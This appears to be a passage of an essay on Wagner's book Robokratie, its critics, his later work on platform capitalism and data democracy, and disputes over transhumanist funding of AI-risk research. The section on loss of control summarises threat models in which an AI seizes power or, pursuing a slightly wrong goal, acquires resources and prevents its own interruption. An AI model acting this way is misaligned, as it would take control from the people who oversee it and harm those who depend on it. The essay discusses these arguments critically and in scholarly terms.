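In his article for *Informatik Spektrum*, a journal for computer scientists, Hesse drew on *Robokratie* and on books by Harald Welzer and Colin Crouch about surveillance and the decline of democracy. He took Wagner's thesis much further than Wagner did. Hesse argued that since nobody could measure the moment of the singularity, somebody would have to proclaim it. People such as Kurzweil and Thiel would act as prophets of the new machine gods. Elections might continue, as they do in Iran, but the machines would have the last word and the prophets would interpret it. This theocracy is Hesse's invention, but readers who know *Robokratie* only through his article could easily attribute it to Wagner.

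Wagner also proposes his own remedies. He wants schools to teach critical thinking about data, and governments to break up monopolies that endanger democracy. He also wants the authorities to check private research institutes and think tanks for compatibility with the constitution and, if necessary, close them. This is more alarming, because a state with that power would hardly be safer for democracy than a rich donor.

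Eichberg was an unusual reader for a left-wing book because he had been a leading theorist of Germany's New Right in the 1970s, before he moved to Denmark and towards the left. His essay ends with a plea for many cultures and ethnic groups against the single future of the singularity, and it echoes "ethnopluralism", the New Right's doctrine that peoples should keep their separate identities. He agreed with Wagner that the dream of immortality comes from a rich elite and that the homeless of New York do not share it.

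But Eichberg also saw that the same machines can mean different things in different places. Danish officials and researchers promoted robots to care for the elderly, and drones to fight fires or carry blood samples. He was suspicious of this too, but he did not think the same thing was happening in provincial Denmark as in California. His view usefully corrects *Robokratie*, since a country with a strong welfare state may adopt the technology without the beliefs that accompany it in California.

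### Ownership, biotechnology and the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*

Wagner gave a talk called "Phase out model Homo Sapiens" on 22 March 2016, according to a programme from the UFZ, an environmental research centre in Leipzig. "Phase out model" is a clumsy translation of *Auslaufmodell*, a word in the subtitle of *Robokratie*. The programme, *Social implications of synthetic biology in energy production* (UFZ, 2016), gives him a twenty-minute slot between a speaker from the German parliament's technology assessment office and one on land grabs in Latin America. Synthetic biology means redesigning organisms or creating new ones, such as algae that produce fuel. The organisers wanted to discuss its social consequences, and Wagner fitted in well enough because he had written about plans to redesign human beings. They listed him as a freelance author, which suggests that he had already left the staff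 of *junge Welt*.

The next year he published *Das Netz in unsere Hand!*, subtitled *Vom digitalen Kapitalismus zur Datendemokratie* ("From Digital Capitalism to Data Democracy"). Soziopolis reviewed it in *Was ist digitaler Kapitalismus?* (2017), together with a book by Philipp Staab on the false promises of growth in the digital economy. The title calls for common control of the internet, which answers the question *Robokratie* had raised of what people should do if they do not want to surrender. Sources outside the book give little detail on how Wagner would transfer that control, or to whom.

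His target there is commonly called platform capitalism, an economy dominated by companies that own the digital services through which others trade and communicate. In an interview with the Australian magazine Overland, the scholar and activist Trebor Scholz complained that a few sites draw most of the web's traffic, and that companies such as Uber and Facebook control huge flows of it with few direct employees. Scholz's alternative is the platform cooperative, a service that its workers or users own together. Wagner may not be proposing the same thing, though it would fit his title.

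In January 2019, Wagner discussed a more modest proposal in *taz*, a new legal form for firms. Perlentaucher quotes him on the working group behind it, which campaigned for "responsible ownership" and wanted to give such firms more entrepreneurial freedom than a foundation has. Andrea Bues had criticized Wagner for measuring every reform against common ownership of the means of production, but here he gave space to a reform that would leave companies in business.

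Wagner published an article on AI risk in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in February 2018. He found it worrying that transhumanists were asking how to keep AI from ending the world and how to give it human values, since they looked forward to the end of biological humanity. He wrote that they already had a large influence on how others thought about the risks, partly because wealthy donors gave them massive support.

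He had prepared this argument in *Robokratie*, using the example of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had helped found the World Transhumanist Association and later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In *Superintelligenz*, Bostrom (2014) warned that a superintelligence might escape human control. According to Eichberg, Wagner spoke of a "citation cartel" in which the prophets of the singularity and those who warn against it lend each other credibility. Bostrom shared the prophets' predictions but viewed them with alarm, a position Eichberg himself called a singularity belief turned inside out.

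Wagner seems to have published little on AI since. Perlentaucher's file on him, last updated in February 2026, contains no later article on the subject, though it covers only a selection of the press. His books since 2022 are about stateless peoples and postwar sociology. As far as is known, his published views on AI predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Self-surrender and loss of control

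On page 28, Wagner sets the two dangers against each other, and there is a decent political reason to do so. If people believe that machines will take over no matter what anyone does, they have little reason to ask who owns the machines now, which benefits the owners. Wagner quotes Elon Musk, who builds AI himself, warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Such a warning also advertises how powerful the product is.

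But people can hand over decisions and then find they cannot take them back. AI-risk researchers usually consider both dangers. In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a future in which AI seizes power and gets rid of humanity by methods that people do not understand. He also describes one in which people keep a superintelligence as an "enslaved god" and use it to develop technology. Wagner's question about who rules is most pressing in that second future, because the outcome depends on who controls the superintelligence.

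In Bostrom's version of the case for loss of control, engineers give a very capable system a goal that differs slightly from what they meant. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so the system has a reason to acquire resources and prevent interruption. The argument does not require a machine that hates people or wants to rule them. Wagner can rightly reply that people are to blame because they chose to build the system and connect it, but that would not help anyone switch it off.

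His question about who owns the machines is still as relevant, since three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. Companies competing for that lead have a motive to hand decision-making to their systems before anyone can be sure of taking it back, so self-surrender looks more like a way of losing control than an alternative to it.

### Whether the funders' beliefs matter

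Others have shared Wagner's suspicion of the donors. An angry opinion piece in Harvard Business Manager, *Vorsicht vor dem Mensch 2.0* ("Beware of Human 2.0"), accuses transhumanists of using large donations to attach themselves to respected universities, where they can pass off their ideas as science or even ethics. The philosopher Émile Torres has attacked a "bundle" of beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL. *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* (Torres and Sirius, 2023) discusses its seven parts, which include transhumanism, belief in the singularity, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

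In Germany the argument has since become more openly political. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*, Patrick Mokre reviews a 2025 book by Rainer Mühlhoff, who argues that transhumanism and longtermism tie AI companies to the Trump government. The political scientist Christopher Coenen discussed a similar theme at a Berlin conference, according to re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Christopher Coenen* (2025). Wagner had connected Thiel's hopes for technology with hostility to the democratic state ten years earlier, before Thiel gave money to Donald Trump's campaign.

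Transhumanists have a fair answer to the claim that they despise human beings, which is that much of what they want continues ordinary medicine. Kleine-Gunk and Sorgner point to cochlear implants, which let deaf people hear by connecting a device to the nervous system, and to a life expectancy that has doubled in 150 years. They also give figures that bear on Eichberg's point about the rich. The first complete reading of a human genome cost three billion dollars, and a laboratory now does it in a morning for less than 1,000 euros, so a technology that only an elite could hope for can become routine. Still, they report the left's fear of a society divided between the enhanced and the rest, and the fall in the price of gene sequencing does not guarantee that immortality would be affordable.

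The AI-risk researchers' best reply is that funding from a transhumanist does not make an argument false. Bostrom does not mention eternal life in his reasoning about goals and resources, and a reader who finds mind uploading absurd can still check each step. It is also hardly suspicious that people who expected superintelligence were the first to worry about it.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger shows that the two do not always go together. Metzinger (2017), in *Silicon Valley is selling an ancient dream of immortality*, described the promises of Kurzweil and Google's founders as a new version of the old wish to escape death. A few months later, Metzinger (2017), in *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft* ("The Compassionate Superintelligence That Does Evil"), asked readers of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* to imagine an AI that understands altruism better than people do and concludes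 that human life contains more suffering than joy. Such an AI might do something terrible out of kindness. The essay appeared two months before Wagner's, in the same newspaper.

This reply only partly answers what Wagner wrote in 2018, because he was complaining about influence over a debate. A donor who expects superintelligence will pay for research on it, and may have no interest in a study of who owns the data centres. Even if the researchers are honest and their results correct, the public may still hear far more about one danger than the other. Governments now fund some AI-risk research too, so the field depends less on such donors than it did in 2018. Anyone could test the charge of a citation cartel by counting who cites whom and comparing the result with other small fields where researchers have all read one another's work.
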